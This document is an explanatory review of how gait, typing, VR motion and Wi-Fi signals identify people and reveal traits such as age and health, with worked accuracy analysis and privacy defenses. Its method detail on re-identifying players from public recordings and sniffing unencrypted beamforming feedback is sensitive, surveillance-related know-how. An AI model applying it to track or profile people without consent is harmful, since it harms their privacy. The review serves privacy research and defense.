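# Inferring identity and sensitive traits from gait, typing and motion data

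## How movement and typing identify people, and how accuracy is measured

Phones, watches, keyboards, game headsets and cameras record how people move for other purposes, such as rotating a screen, counting steps or moving an avatar. People differ slightly in how they walk, type and hold things, so these recordings also contain information about who they are, and sometimes about their age, sex, health or mood. Good recordings of gait, the way a person walks, used to be hard to get. *SoK* (Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 papers on motion data from virtual and augmented reality headsets, lists distance, outdoor conditions and recruiting volunteers among the old obstacles. Sensors worn on the body remove most of these obstacles.

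A phone's accelerometer measures acceleration along three axes, and its gyroscope measures rotation. Phones use these readings to detect how they are being held, and even a web page can get about 60 readings a second. In *A-GE*, Gharib, Cascone and Zizi (2026) used six-second recordings from handheld phones to check ages. Participants only had to hold the phone, without walking or performing a set task. The program, a product of the company Aerendir, identified whether someone was at least 16 with up to 93.8% accuracy, when tested on people whose recordings were not used in training. From the same recordings, one model told men from women with 72.6% accuracy, and another estimated exact age with an average error of 8.5 years. A third model, built to tell the left hand from the right, did little better than guessing.

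Readings like these are *incidental behavioral data*, records of how someone moves, walks, types or moves their eyes that a device collects as a by-product of another function. A *behavioral biometric* is a pattern in how a person acts, such as gait or typing rhythm, that a system can use to recognize them. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards agency's rules for logging in to government services, list gait, typing speed, mouse movements and the angle at which someone holds a phone alongside fingerprints and faces.

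Movement and typing data have different uses, and accuracy means something different in each. *Verification* is a one-to-one check of whether new data comes from the person claimed, as when a phone checks whether its owner is holding it. *Identification* searches a set of people, the *candidate set*, for the one who produced the data. *Attribute inference* estimates a trait, such as sex, age, illness or mood, from data that does not explicitly include it. It requires neither a name nor an earlier recording of the person, so it works on strangers. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Vocabulary — Part 37* (2022), the international standard for the field's terms, calls an estimated trait a "biometric property" and classifies it as biometric data, though privacy laws define biometric data in various other ways.

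### From sensor readings to a match

Typing is the easiest case to follow by hand. Amin and Di Iorio (2025), in *A Review of Several Keystroke Dynamics Methods*, print a few lines of a raw keyboard log. Someone presses A and lets go 93 milliseconds later, waits 203 milliseconds, then presses M for 125. Those hold times and gaps are the *features*, the measurements that the system keeps. In one of the methods that they tested, the *template* (the stored pattern of a known person against which the system compares new data) is simply the average of the features over that person's earlier typing. The system then computes how far new typing lies from the average:

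$$d^2=(x-m)^{T}S^{-1}(x-m)$$

Here $x$ is the new set of features, $m$ is the template, and $S$ is a table of how much each feature normally varies and how the features vary together. Dividing by the variation gives an unusual value more weight in a steady feature than in an erratic one. If $d$ falls below a chosen threshold, the system accepts the typist.

Identifying people by their walk follows the same procedure but takes more preparation. *Walking Fingerprinting Using Wrist Accelerometry During Activities of Daily Living in NHANES* (Koffman, Muschelli and Crainiceanu, 2025) used data from a US health survey in which about 15,000 people wore wristbands for up to a week. Nobody had marked when they were walking, so a pattern-matching program first searched the recordings for strides and picked out walks of at least ten seconds. The bands took 80 readings a second. The researchers paired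 each reading with the one 0.15 seconds before it and counted how many pairs fell into each cell of a 12-by-12 grid, then did the same for delays of 0.30 and 0.45 seconds. This gave 432 counts for each second of walking, which roughly describe its rhythm. Using 135 such seconds per person, they trained a classifier for each participant to separate that person's walking from everybody else's, and this stored classifier takes the place of the template.

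Newer systems often let a neural network choose the features. The network turns a recording into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Systems built for recognition are trained to place embeddings of the same person close together, so two recordings can be compared by the distance between their embeddings. In *A Gait Foundation Model Predicts Multi-System Health Phenotypes from 3D Skeletal Motion*, Gabet, Kohn and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,414 adults with a depth camera during five movement tasks and converted the recordings into moving skeletons. They trained a network to fill in hidden parts of each sequence, not to recognize people, and gave it no identity labels. Its embeddings still contained individual signatures that stayed stable across repeat visits.

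Only the training labels make this procedure specific to identity. Ibragimov and colleagues explain that an attacker can turn a recognition model into a sex classifier by keeping the same motion data and learning algorithm and replacing the participant numbers with "male" and "female". Gabet and colleagues did much the same with health records. Simple statistical models built on their embeddings separated men from women almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen man as more likely male than a randomly chosen woman; 0.5 is guessing.) Other models estimated body mass index, and their estimates had a correlation of about 0.9 with the measured values. The embeddings also improved predictions of diagnoses such as depression and diabetes beyond those based on age, body mass index and abdominal fat.

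Those results come mostly from healthy volunteers performing standard tasks in front of a laboratory camera, so they do not carry over to a camera in a corridor. The neural network was hardly needed to tell the sexes apart, because ordinary measurements such as step rate and stride length already reached an AUC of 0.96.

The same relabeling works on wrist data. *Learning Human Health and Diseases from 24-hour Wrist Movement* (2026) tests embeddings of wristband recordings from UK Biobank, a large British health study, as predictors of 102 diseases that participants already had and 87 that they might develop later. The embeddings first had to be tuned on disease records. This need for recordings from many people whose sex or diagnosis is already known is probably the main practical limit on attribute inference in general. There is also less published research on attribute inference than on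 recognition. Of the 62 papers in the headset review that attack motion privacy, 49 study recognition, eight study health and eight study demographics.

### Thresholds and errors

No one types a sentence or crosses a room in exactly the same way twice. A comparison therefore gives a score, and someone has to decide how close is close enough. Two error rates follow from that choice:

- The *false match rate* is the share of comparisons between different people that a system wrongly accepts as the same person.
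- The *false non-match rate* is the share of comparisons of a person with their own template that a system wrongly rejects.

A looser threshold raises the false match rate and lowers the false non-match rate; a stricter one does the reverse. At some threshold the two are equally frequent, and the error rate at that point is the *equal error rate*. Papers like to report it because it puts a whole system into one number. It is a fair way to compare two methods on the same data, but few operators would want to run a system at that setting. NIST notes that designers usually choose a threshold with few false matches, since a rejected user can just try again. (Many papers write "false acceptance rate" and "false rejection rate" for the same pair. ISO/IEC reserves those names for complete login transactions, as opposed to single comparisons.)

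### The same error rates in a search and in a login

Suppose a gait system has a false match rate of 1% and a false non-match rate of 12%. These figures are invented but plausible. An operator compares a recording of one unknown walker with the templates of 10,000 people, one of whom is the walker.

The system has an 88% chance of flagging the right person and a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each of the other 9,999. On average, a search therefore returns about 100.9 hits, of which 0.88 are right, so less than 1% of hits are correct. If the walker is not among the 10,000, the system still returns about 100 hits, all of them wrong.

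The size of the candidate set does nearly all the work here, as the same calculation for smaller searches makes plain:

| People searched, including the right one | Wrong hits to expect | Chance of at least one wrong hit | Share of hits that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 9% | 91% |
| 100 | 1 | 63% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 10 | over 99.9% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 100 | practically certain | 0.9% |

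The third column is $1-(1-p)^{n}$, where $p$ is the false match rate and $n$ is the number of wrong people in the search. The formula assumes that all comparisons are independent and equally error-prone, which real ones are not. *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* (2021) presents this kind of estimate for face searches and adds that people from a group with many members in the database get more false matches than others.

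On a phone, the same system makes one comparison per login. If 100 of 10,000 attempts come from impostors, the system accepts about 8,712 of the 9,900 genuine attempts and one of the 100 false ones, so practically every acceptance is correct. The other 1,188 genuine attempts fail, and the owner has to try again. Error rates that make a search nearly worthless are tolerable here because the person at the phone is usually its owner and the system has only one chance per attempt to be wrong.

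NIST would not accept a system with a 1% false match rate. It requires a rate of 1 in 10,000 or better, which is a hundred times stricter, and recommends a false non-match rate under 5%. It also allows biometrics only together with a physical device the user holds, partly because the false match rate covers only impostors who make no effort to imitate the victim. A system with a 1% rate could still be useful as an extra check behind a password.

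Many identification systems avoid returning too many matches by ranking the candidates and showing only the best few, but ranking also becomes less accurate as the candidate set grows. *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size* (2019) reports that the share of searches that rank the right person first falls linearly with the logarithm of the set's size, while the equal error rate stays about the same. A good equal error rate from a small study therefore doesn't show how accurate a large search will be. Face recognition has the same problem because a larger database is more likely to contain a strong lookalike, as *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) explains.

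### Three questions for any accuracy figure

A claim of "95% accuracy" is hard to interpret without knowing how many candidates there were, whether the test data came from the same session as the training data, and how accurate random guessing would have been.

Identifying people correctly half the time is no better than guessing when there are two candidates, but it is extraordinary with 55,000, roughly the number of players that researchers have searched among in virtual reality, because chance would score about 0.0018%. Ibragimov and colleagues, who give this comparison, found that the 50 papers on privacy defenses in their review tested on between 4 and 56,082 people, with a median of 61. Only one paper measured how its result changed with the number of candidates. The way a result is worded can also obscure this number. Koffman and colleagues report that the correct person was in the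 top 1% of predictions 96% of the time. This is impressive for a wristband and unlabeled data, but the top 1% of more than 10,000 people is still over 100 names.

A *session* is one continuous recording. Because a person's shoes and mood and the sensor's position stay the same throughout, a system may partly be recognizing the session rather than the person. Accuracy can drop steeply on a later day. Koffman and colleagues had earlier identified 153 people with 98% accuracy, but with 54% when at least a week separated the training and test recordings, which is still about eighty times better than chance. *MultiGait* (2026) found that current systems fail to carry over between sessions for a whole range of sensors. Tests of attribute inference can mislead in a similar way if recordings of one person appear in both training and test data, because a model can recognize the person and repeat the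 stored label without having learned anything about age or illness. Gharib and colleagues guarded against this in their age test by using entirely different people for training and testing.

The chance score is easy to work out for a search, but it is easily forgotten for a trait. If 2% of a group has some disease, a program that calls everyone healthy is 98% accurate. In the phone study, 286 of the 359 people in the final test group were 16 or older, so answering "16 or over" every time would have scored 80%. The age result still holds, because accuracy was about the same on a subset with equal numbers in each age group, where guessing gets 50%. However, accuracy was uneven, and on a subset also balanced by sex, the program misclassified 8 of the 32 adult women as under 16.

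The sex result looks weaker. Men made up 178 of the 273 people in the development group. With that mix, always answering "male" would be right 65% of the time, not far below the model's 72.6%. The model's AUC of 0.81 does not depend on the mix and is well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Six seconds of holding a phone therefore contain some information about sex, but too little to rely on for any one person.

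## Identifying 55,000 virtual reality players by how they move

Beat Saber is a virtual reality game in which players wear a headset and use two handheld controllers as swords to slice flying blocks in time with music. Many players compete on BeatLeader, an independent public leaderboard. Ibragimov and Ragan (2026) explain in *Why User Studies and Participant Experience Reporting Matter for VR Motion Privacy?* that players who submit a score must also submit a recording of their head and hand movements, so that the leaderboard can check for cheating. Anyone can download these recordings.

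Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion*, tested whether movement alone reveals who is playing, using 2.67 million recordings from 55,541 players in more than 40 countries. They trained their system on about five minutes of movement per player. Given 100 seconds of movement from a different session, it identified the right player out of all 55,541 in 94.33% of cases. Accuracy was 73.20% with ten seconds of movement and 48.45% with two. Earlier virtual reality experiments had tried to identify people from groups of at most 511.

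### Features and classifier

The headset and two controllers each report seven numbers per frame, three for position and four for rotation. For each second of play, the system reduces each number to its minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation, which gives 105 features (3 devices × 7 numbers × 5 statistics).

Nair and colleagues computed the 105 features twice for every block a player hit, once for the second before the cut and once for the second after. They added 22 numbers describing the block and the cut, such as the block's position and the sword's speed, so that the system could compare players doing the same thing. This gave 232 features per hit. In a trial with 500 players, the system identified the player from a single hit 83.8% of the time when the features covered one undivided second, and 93.2% of the time when they covered the seconds before and after the cut separately.

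The classifier was LightGBM, a program that builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the previous ones. Its training time and memory use grew with the square of the number of players, and a single classifier for everybody would have needed nearly four terabytes of memory. The researchers therefore built three layers of smaller ones:

1. They split the players into ten groups of about 5,500 and trained one classifier per group. Each classifier returns a name even if the right player belongs to another group, but usually with a lower probability. Taking the most probable name was right 90.2% of the time.
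2. They shuffled the players into ten new groups and trained ten more classifiers. A wrong name that happens to score well in one grouping rarely does so in the other, so combining the two layers raised accuracy to 91.0%.
3. On separate recordings, they noted which players the first two layers mistook for one another, and trained an extra classifier for each cluster of similar players. This brought accuracy to 94.3%.

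The combination in the second step chooses the player $u$ with the highest value of

$$\log p_1(u)+\log p_2(u)$$

where $p_1(u)$ and $p_2(u)$ are the probabilities that the two layers assign to that player.

The system always returns one of the 55,541 names, so it would also name someone who wasn't in the training data. The 94% figure doesn't cover that case, because every player in the test was also in the training data.

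### Body size, movement and equipment

The two most useful of the 232 features were the headset's greatest heights before and after the cut, which mostly reflect how tall the player is. The next six seem to measure arm reach. Nair and colleagues estimate that these eight features together carry about 12 bits of information, enough to tell apart roughly 4,000 people ($2^{12}$). Telling apart 55,541 people takes 15.8 bits, so body size alone could not have produced the result.

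Across all 232 features, fixed measurements account for 22.9% of the model's information gain (how much the features helped the trees sort players), movement for 73.9% and the details of the blocks for 3.2%. These percentages don't measure accuracy, so a model using only the fixed measurements would not necessarily identify 22.9% of players.

In smaller groups, identification can rely mostly on body size. *A Large-Scale Study of Personal Identifiability of Virtual Reality Motion Over Time* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2023) discusses an earlier experiment that identified 95% of 511 people while they watched 360-degree videos. The viewers mostly stood still, which made it easy to measure their height and how they held the controllers.

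Practice also seems to make players easier to identify. The system identified more than 99.5% of players who had submitted at least 100 recordings, but did much worse on those with five or fewer. Because Nair and colleagues used the same number of training samples for everyone, they attribute the difference to muscle memory, which would make experienced players repeat their movements more exactly. That is plausible, but frequent players' samples could also come from many more sessions, and Miller and colleagues found that short samples from several sessions identify people better than long samples from a few.

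The classifier may identify players partly by their equipment. The researchers withheld each player's headset model from it, but a companion study, discussed below, inferred the type of headset quite reliably from similar motion data. Knowing the headset can only narrow the search, since thousands of players own the same model.

### Other days and other games

Nair and colleagues split each player's data by session, using 70% of sessions for training, 10% for finding similar players, 10% for tuning and 10% for the final test. They counted recordings as one session if no more than ten minutes passed between them. Training and test data nearly always came from different days, so the system could not identify players just by where they stood in the room on a particular day. This test is stricter than those used in most earlier studies.

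This test still covers only one game, in which players make the same kinds of swing thousands of times. That repetition is close to ideal for comparing people, and conversation is a harder case. *Effect of Duration and Delay on the Identifiability of VR Motion* (Miller, Nair and colleagues, 2024) studied 183 students who met in virtual reality once a week for eight weeks, mainly for discussions and building activities. When training and test data came from the same meetings, the model identified the right student from five minutes of movement 71.7% of the time, and identified every student when given five minutes from each of the eight meetings. When it was trained on the first six weeks and tested on the last two, its accuracy was 49.2% with five minutes of movement and 77.6% with two full meetings. Random guessing would be right about 0.5% of the time.

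Longer gaps made recognition harder. With one meeting as training data, the model favored the right student over another chosen at random 86.3% of the time after one week and 74.4% after seven (guessing would give 50%). The researchers project that a model as good as the best Beat Saber ones would take over 40 weeks to fall to 90% accuracy among ten people. They rightly urge caution about this figure, because it applies the rate of decline from one activity and model to another. *Deep Learning for Virtual Reality User Identification* (Frizzo, Genilotti and colleagues, 2026) cites some direct evidence for Beat Saber-like play, a field study of only 15 participants in which accuracy fell from 86% to 71% over time.

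Frizzo and colleagues used recordings of 71 people playing Half-Life: Alyx, an adventure game in which players walk, fight and solve puzzles. They trained several kinds of neural network on play from one day and tested them on play from another. The networks identified players most accurately from accelerations and least accurately from positions, which supports the view that people differ in how they move as well as in their size. All the networks became more accurate when given more minutes of play.

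Changing the game makes identification harder than changing the day does, at least for simple methods. In *Movement- and Traffic-based User Identification in Commercial Virtual Reality Applications*, Baldoni, Benhamadi and colleagues (2025) studied 60 people who each played two of four commercial games, with 30 people per game. They trained classifiers on the first eight minutes of data and tested them on the next two. The best classifiers identified over 95% of samples in Beat Saber and a forklift simulator, and around 80% in a war game and a cooking game, where players often move by pressing a button. When they trained on one game and tested on the other, accuracy stayed below 30%, compared with 3.3% for guessing.

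More sophisticated methods may do better. Frizzo and colleagues report that a 2025 experiment by Schach and others reached 78.5% accuracy across five games, using a network that learns to judge whether two recordings come from the same person. Their one-sentence summary doesn't give the number of people or say whether the network had already trained on each person's play in the game used for testing, so the figure is hard to compare with Baldoni's. Tracking somebody from a rhythm game into a virtual meeting is probably possible to some degree, but the 94% result is not evidence that it would work nearly that often.

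### Guessing age, income and politics

*Inferring Private Personal Attributes of Virtual Reality Users* (Nair, Rack and colleagues, 2023) tested whether recordings from the same leaderboard could also reveal personal attributes. The researchers invited BeatLeader users to answer about 50 questions about their background, health, equipment and other subjects. The 1,006 respondents also shared their profiles, from which the researchers downloaded up to 100 recordings per person. They sorted 45 of the answers into two categories, such as an income above or below $100,000, and trained a neural network to predict each one. The networks used only the first 1,024 frames of a recording, which last between 7 and 17 seconds depending on the headset.

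For every trait, the researchers set aside ten people from each side of the divide for testing, so guessing would score 50%. A network judged all 100 recordings of a person, and the average decided the answer. These are some of the results:

| Trait | People classified correctly, out of 20 | Single recordings classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Type of headset | 18 | 74% |
| Age | 17 | 71% |
| Income | 17 | 61% |
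| Height | 15 | 63% |
| Sex | 13 | 59% |
| Ethnicity | 13 | 60% |
| Any physical disability | 12 | 57% |
| Any mental disability | 11 | 49% |
| Political orientation | 10 | 50% |

Nair and colleagues conclude that motion data reveals at least 37 of the 45 traits, because the networks beat chance on single recordings with high statistical significance. This count is too high because the significance test treats the 2,000 recordings behind each trait as independent, when they come from only 20 people. A network that classifies one person correctly by luck will tend to do so in all 100 of that person's recordings.

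Counting people instead leaves only six of the 45 traits significant at the same level: headset type, controller type, controller grip, total playing time, age and income. Even for these, 20 people is a small sample, so a network that classifies 17 of them correctly could reasonably have a true accuracy between about 62% and 97%.

Age and income are therefore the only personal traits here with decent support, and the income result may be indirect. Older players may earn more, and richer players may buy different headsets. The researchers acknowledge that many of their results could come from hidden correlations like these. They give political orientation as a likely example, although their network predicted it no better than chance. Respondents supplied all the labels themselves, and over 80% of them were male.

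The result for sex is surprisingly weak, given that Gabet and colleagues separated men from women almost perfectly with a depth camera. But their camera captured the whole body during standard movement tasks, while a Beat Saber recording covers only the head and hands of someone reacting to blocks. How much a recording reveals about a trait depends heavily on the sensor and the activity, so a good result in one setting is only weak evidence that the trait can be inferred in another.

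### Who can obtain the data

BeatLeader's recordings are public, but most motion data passes through fewer hands. Ibragimov and colleagues divide the possible attackers in their 2026 review into three groups according to how they get access:

- The maker of the headset or its operating system receives the movements directly from the sensors, at full quality and before any privacy software can alter them.
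- Apps and other players receive movements during use. An app gets them from the headset's software, while another player can film an avatar and estimate the positions of its joints from the video.
- Researchers, companies or anyone else may later read stored recordings, such as research datasets, app logs and leaderboards. They have to make do with whatever was kept, but nobody may ever find out that they looked.

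Someone who can only watch network traffic may also be able to identify players. Baldoni and colleagues tested this with a headset that exchanged data with a nearby computer. Using only the sizes, numbers and timing of the data packets, they correctly identified the player in 82% to 84% of samples from 30 players, depending on the game. The training and test data came from the same session, so accuracy on another day could be much lower.

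The field has grown quickly, with 100 of the 134 papers in the review appearing after August 2022. Ibragimov and colleagues suggest that papers on attacks focus on recognition partly because criminals can use it directly. If a password leaks from one account, an attacker could use the owner's movements to find their other accounts and try the same password there.

### Defenses that alter the movements

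A multiplayer game has to send out a player's movements in some form to animate their avatar, so most defenses against identification change the movements slightly before anyone else receives them.

Degrading motion data does little to prevent identification, because long recordings compensate for poor quality. The 2024 paper *Effect of Data Degradation on Motion Re-Identification* tested added random noise, lower frame rates, rounded values and recordings of a single dimension, and reports that a model could still identify everyone from a full session.

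Another approach hides specific measurements. Nair, Garrido and Song built MetaGuard, a program that *Going Incognito in the Metaverse* (2022) presents as an "incognito mode" for virtual reality. It adds random noise to quantities such as height and arm span, following the rules of *differential privacy*. Under these rules, any two people must be almost equally likely to produce any given output. Formally, if $M$ is the program that adds the noise, $x$ and $x'$ are two possible heights, and $S$ is any set of outputs, then

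$$\Pr[M(x)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in S]$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more noise and better protection. Players choose the level of protection with a slider. The program suggests strong protection for social apps and the weakest for competitive games like Beat Saber, where the noise would spoil players' aim.

MetaGuard's guarantee holds only for the measurements to which it adds noise, and it adds none to rotation. In *Deep Motion Masking for Secure, Usable, and Scalable Real-Time Anonymization*, Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on 400 recordings from each of 500 players. The network identified the right player 84% of the time from 30 seconds of a single number, the amount by which the left hand was rotated.

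Their alternative, deep motion masking, learns what to change. The researchers first trained one network to recognize whether two recordings show the same level of the game, regardless of player, and another to recognize whether they show the same player, regardless of level. They then trained a third network, the anonymizer, to alter recordings so that the first network's embedding stays the same and the second's changes. The anonymizer also receives 32 random numbers, which determine the false identity. A player keeps the same numbers throughout a session and gets new ones for the next, so other people see one consistent false identity per session. A final network removes jitter. The process takes less than a millisecond per frame.

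The researchers compared the two defenses on 1,000 players, using attackers who trained on one session and tried to identify players in another. Some attackers trained on unaltered recordings. Others knew about the defense and trained on altered ones. For the strongest of the three attack models, accuracy was as follows:

| Recordings | Attacker trained on unaltered data | Attacker trained on altered data |
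|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| MetaGuard | 81.3% | 96.3% |
| Deep motion masking | 3.7% | 0.1% |

MetaGuard thus gives almost no protection against an attacker who prepares for it. Worryingly, Ibragimov and colleagues report that 26 of the 50 papers on defenses tested only attackers who did not know about the defense. The last figure in the table, which equals guessing, probably overstates the protection too, because the anonymizer trained against a network of the same design as the attacker's. The other two models reached 1.2% and 3.5% when trained on masked data.

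Masking makes movements somewhat less precise. In simulated play, it changed the sword's distance from the center of a block by an average of 6.5 centimeters and the angle of the swing by about 5 degrees. Scores changed by 0.7%. That would hardly bother a casual player, but Nair and colleagues advise against masking for remote surgery or professional competitions. In a survey of 182 people, most of them expert players, respondents flagged masked recordings as altered only slightly more often than unaltered ones, which they wrongly flagged 18% of the time. They flagged recordings altered by MetaGuard almost three times as often as masked ones.

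Deep motion masking has no mathematical guarantee, and the researchers tried it only on Beat Saber. They also assumed that attackers cannot link a player's masked sessions by other means, but an account name would link them. The researchers did not test whether an attacker with many masked sessions from one player might learn to identify that player, even though the masking changes between sessions.

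Researchers disagree about whether hiding identity is enough. Nair and colleagues argue that a guess about somebody's age or health does little harm if no one can connect it to that person. Ibragimov and colleagues would test each inference separately, since a defense against recognition may not prevent the others. Separate testing seems safer, because an app can treat a player differently based on a guessed age without learning who the player is.

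Newer headsets also track the eyes, which gives attackers another source of identifying data. If a headset blurs the eye data but sends the head data unchanged, an attacker can use the head data instead. Researchers had only tested defenses for the two separately, so *Exploring the Uncoordinated Privacy Protections of Eye Tracking and VR Motion Data* (Aziz and Komogortsev, 2024) combined a defense for eye movements with one for head movements.

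Ibragimov and Ragan showed 286 people Beat Saber recordings altered with noise, smoothing or a reduced frame rate, which moved the hands by average distances of 1 to 11 centimeters. Participants' ratings, such as how delayed the movements looked and how much they trusted the protection, explained their willingness to share a recording much better than the distance did. But of the 30 defenses in the review that operate while someone is using the headset, only ten come with a user study.

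None of the software defenses above protects players from the company that makes the headset, because it has the original movement data before the software changes it. Only three of the 50 defense papers address this. Their methods are wearing different shoes to change one's gait, covering the eye-tracking sensors or deliberately moving differently. All of these are tiring or make the headset work less well. For now, the main protection against a headset maker is that it is a known company that has to obey the law and could damage its reputation.

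## Recognizing people by their walk with cameras, lidar and Wi-Fi

Cameras, laser scanners and Wi-Fi routers can record someone's walk from several meters away. Unlike virtual reality players, the people recorded don't need to wear or carry a device, and they may not have agreed to be recorded. This makes gait recognition attractive to police and intelligence agencies. It also means that equipment installed to count visitors or provide internet access might be able to recognize people who walk past.

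### How a video of a walk becomes a match

Most gait recognition systems first separate the walker from the background in every frame of the video and keep only the silhouette, so that they can't recognize people by their face or the color of their clothes. They then scale all the silhouettes to the same size, because people look bigger when they are closer to the camera.

Next, a neural network turns the sequence of silhouettes into an embedding. In a common design, the network analyzes each silhouette separately, divides the result into horizontal strips from head to feet, and keeps the strongest responses in each strip over the whole walk. Training often uses three walks at a time: a walk $a$, another walk $p$ by the same person, and a walk $n$ by someone else. The training program adjusts the network to reduce

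$$\max(0,\; d(a,p)-d(a,n)+m)$$

where $d$ is the distance between two embeddings and $m$ is a fixed margin. This value reaches zero once the two walks by the same person are closer together than the walks by different people, by at least the margin. To identify a new walker, the system picks the person whose stored embedding is nearest.

A silhouette also shows a person's build and the outline of their hair and clothes. *MultiGait* notes that it is often unclear how much "gait" recognition relies on body shape rather than movement.

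### How Wi-Fi records a walk

Radio waves travel from a router to a laptop along many paths, bouncing off walls, furniture and people. A person who walks through the room changes some of these paths. Wi-Fi spreads its signal over many narrow frequencies, and for each of them the received signal is roughly

$$y=Hx+n$$

where $x$ is the signal sent, $H$ is the effect of the surroundings and $n$ is noise. Every transmission begins with a pattern that the receiver already knows, so the receiver can estimate $H$ and use it to correct errors in the rest. Engineers call these estimates *channel state information*. A series of them shows how the surroundings change over time.

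This information is hard to get at, because it normally stays inside the network card. Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025), in *BFId*, cite an estimate that less than 6% of the Wi-Fi devices in use allow programs to read it. But a feature called beamforming, introduced with Wi-Fi 5, makes similar information much easier to collect. It lets a router with several antennas aim its signal at a device:

1. The router announces a measurement and sends a known signal.
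2. Each participating device estimates the channel from this signal and compresses the result into a set of angles.
3. The device sends the angles back, and the router uses them to aim.

The devices send these reports, called *beamforming feedback*, without encryption, so anyone within range can record them with an ordinary Wi-Fi card and without the network's password. A single listener receives the reports of every device on the network, each describing a different path through the room. The person walking through the room doesn't need to carry a phone, because other people's laptops supply the data. Xiao (2025) found these reports in 86% of Wi-Fi 5 and Wi-Fi 6 devices.

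### The BFId experiment

Todt, Morsbach and Strufe of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany recorded 197 people walking through a room with a Wi-Fi network and got usable beamforming feedback for 161 of them. Each person walked normally 40 times, then repeated the walk faster, with a backpack, with a crate of bottles and through a turnstile. Four devices on the network sent this feedback from different positions, one of them in the neighboring room.

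The researchers trained a simple neural network on 80% of the normal walks, with about 40 reports per walk. It identified the right person 99.5% of the time on the remaining walks, compared with 0.6% for guessing. Accuracy stayed above 90% when they used only 20% of the walks for training, and fell only slightly when they deleted many of the reports. The network also recognized people reliably when they hurried or carried something, although it had trained only on normal walks. The same kind of network reached only 82.4% accuracy with channel state information, which is more detailed. The researchers suggest that compressing this information into angles may remove noise.

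A network trained on reports from one device was right less than 5% of the time on reports from devices in other positions. The patterns it learned are therefore specific to one signal path through the room. An attacker would need separate training data for each path, and moving the router might make that data useless.

The researchers also tested whether the network was recognizing something about the room at the time of the recording. They had recorded the empty room for 45 seconds before each participant entered. When they gave the network these recordings, its top two guesses matched the previous or next participant only 2.3% of the time. They concluded that the network was recognizing people's bodies, but this test can't rule out that it was recognizing shoes, clothes or the contents of pockets, which leave the room with the person.

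Todt and colleagues describe a possible attack in which a government records people through a coffee shop's Wi-Fi. On ordinary days, the signal from a person's phone would label the recordings of their walk. If they later left the phone at home to attend a protest, the system would recognize them by their walk alone. The system would have to recognize people across different days, but the experiment didn't test this because each participant came only once.

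The conditions were also favorable in other ways. The researchers generated heavy network traffic to trigger frequent reports, only one person walked at a time, and nobody wore loose clothes or heels. Like the Beat Saber system, this one could only identify people in its training data.

### The same people months later

In September 2026 the same laboratory published *MultiGait*, which tests recognition across visits. The researchers recorded 199 people with eight types of sensors at once, each in four positions. They used ordinary video cameras, depth cameras (which measure distance), near-infrared cameras (which work like night vision) and thermal cameras (which record body heat). They also used lidar (which scans with laser pulses), radar and the two kinds of Wi-Fi data. The first session took place in November 2024. Of the participants, 64 returned in February or March 2025, including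 28 who came in both months.

For the same-session test, the researchers trained and tested on different walks from one visit. For the other test, they used the second session for testing and all other sessions for training. These are the best results for each sensor across all the recognition systems and positions:

| Sensor | Same session | Different session |
|---|---|---|
| Video camera | 100.0% | 73.2% |
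| Depth camera | 100.0% | 76.7% |
| Near-infrared camera | 100.0% | 53.8% |
| Thermal camera | 100.0% | 71.7% |
| Lidar | 100.0% | 78.4% |
| Radar | 83.4% | 9.1% |
| Wi-Fi channel state information | 99.6% | 2.1% |
| Wi-Fi beamforming feedback | 99.3% | 1.2% |

Guessing among 199 people would be right about 0.5% of the time. The researchers write that radar and Wi-Fi do not significantly exceed chance in the second test. This seems right for Wi-Fi but too strong for radar, whose best result is about 18 times the accuracy of guessing, though still far too low to be useful.

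The beamforming result comes from the BFId system. Its 99.3% in the same session probably doesn't independently confirm the earlier 99.5%, because both papers describe recordings from November 2024 with the same router model, network cards and walking tasks. The 1.2% is new and means BFId can't carry out the coffee shop attack across months, though it might still follow someone around a building for an afternoon.

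### Why accuracy falls

The researchers hypothesize that the radar and Wi-Fi systems depend more on the recording session than the camera systems do because of how they learn. Most of the radar and Wi-Fi systems are classifiers with one output per known person, trained to assign each recording to the right name. If all of a person's training walks come from one visit, that day's shoes predict the name as well as the person's gait does, so the classifier may rely on the shoes. Most of the camera systems instead learn to compare recordings with one another.

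They haven't tested this hypothesis directly, and the existing results are mixed. The choice of system certainly matters. On the same video recordings from hip height, one camera system identified people correctly 58.6% of the time in a different session, and another only 11.5%. But the accuracy of FreeSense, a Wi-Fi system that compares recordings directly, also dropped to less than 2% across sessions. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because FreeSense was right just 19% to 35% of the time even within a session.

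The BFId system failed when the researchers switched to a device in another position, so another possible cause is that small changes in the placement of antennas or furniture between November and February altered the Wi-Fi patterns, even if everyone walked the same way.

*MultiGait* leaves open whether the methods are inadequate or the signals contain too little stable information. Camera and lidar signals clearly contain some lasting information, because the best systems still recognize about three in four walks after months. The Wi-Fi results show no sign of this so far. The researchers expect better systems now that they have data from several sessions, and they recommend trying the comparison approach on radar and Wi-Fi.

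### Outdoor cameras and changes of clothing

Much larger datasets exist for video. *DPAGait* (2026) describes four that researchers commonly use. GREW contains 128,000 video sequences of 26,000 people in public places, and Gait3D over 25,000 sequences of 4,000 people from 39 surveillance cameras. On these two, recent systems rank the right person first in roughly four searches out of five:

- *Gait Recognition via Collaborating Discriminative and Generative Diffusion Models* (2025) reports 81.2% on GREW and 78.3% on Gait3D.
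- *Learning Geometric Invariance for Gait Recognition* (2026) reports 81.0% and 76.7%.
- *BarbieGait* (2026) reports 80.2% and 76.5%.

These results are impressive for uncontrolled footage of so many people. But *BarbieGait* points out that clothing varies little in both datasets, and each covers only a single session. The results are therefore little evidence of how well a system would recognize somebody next month in a different coat.

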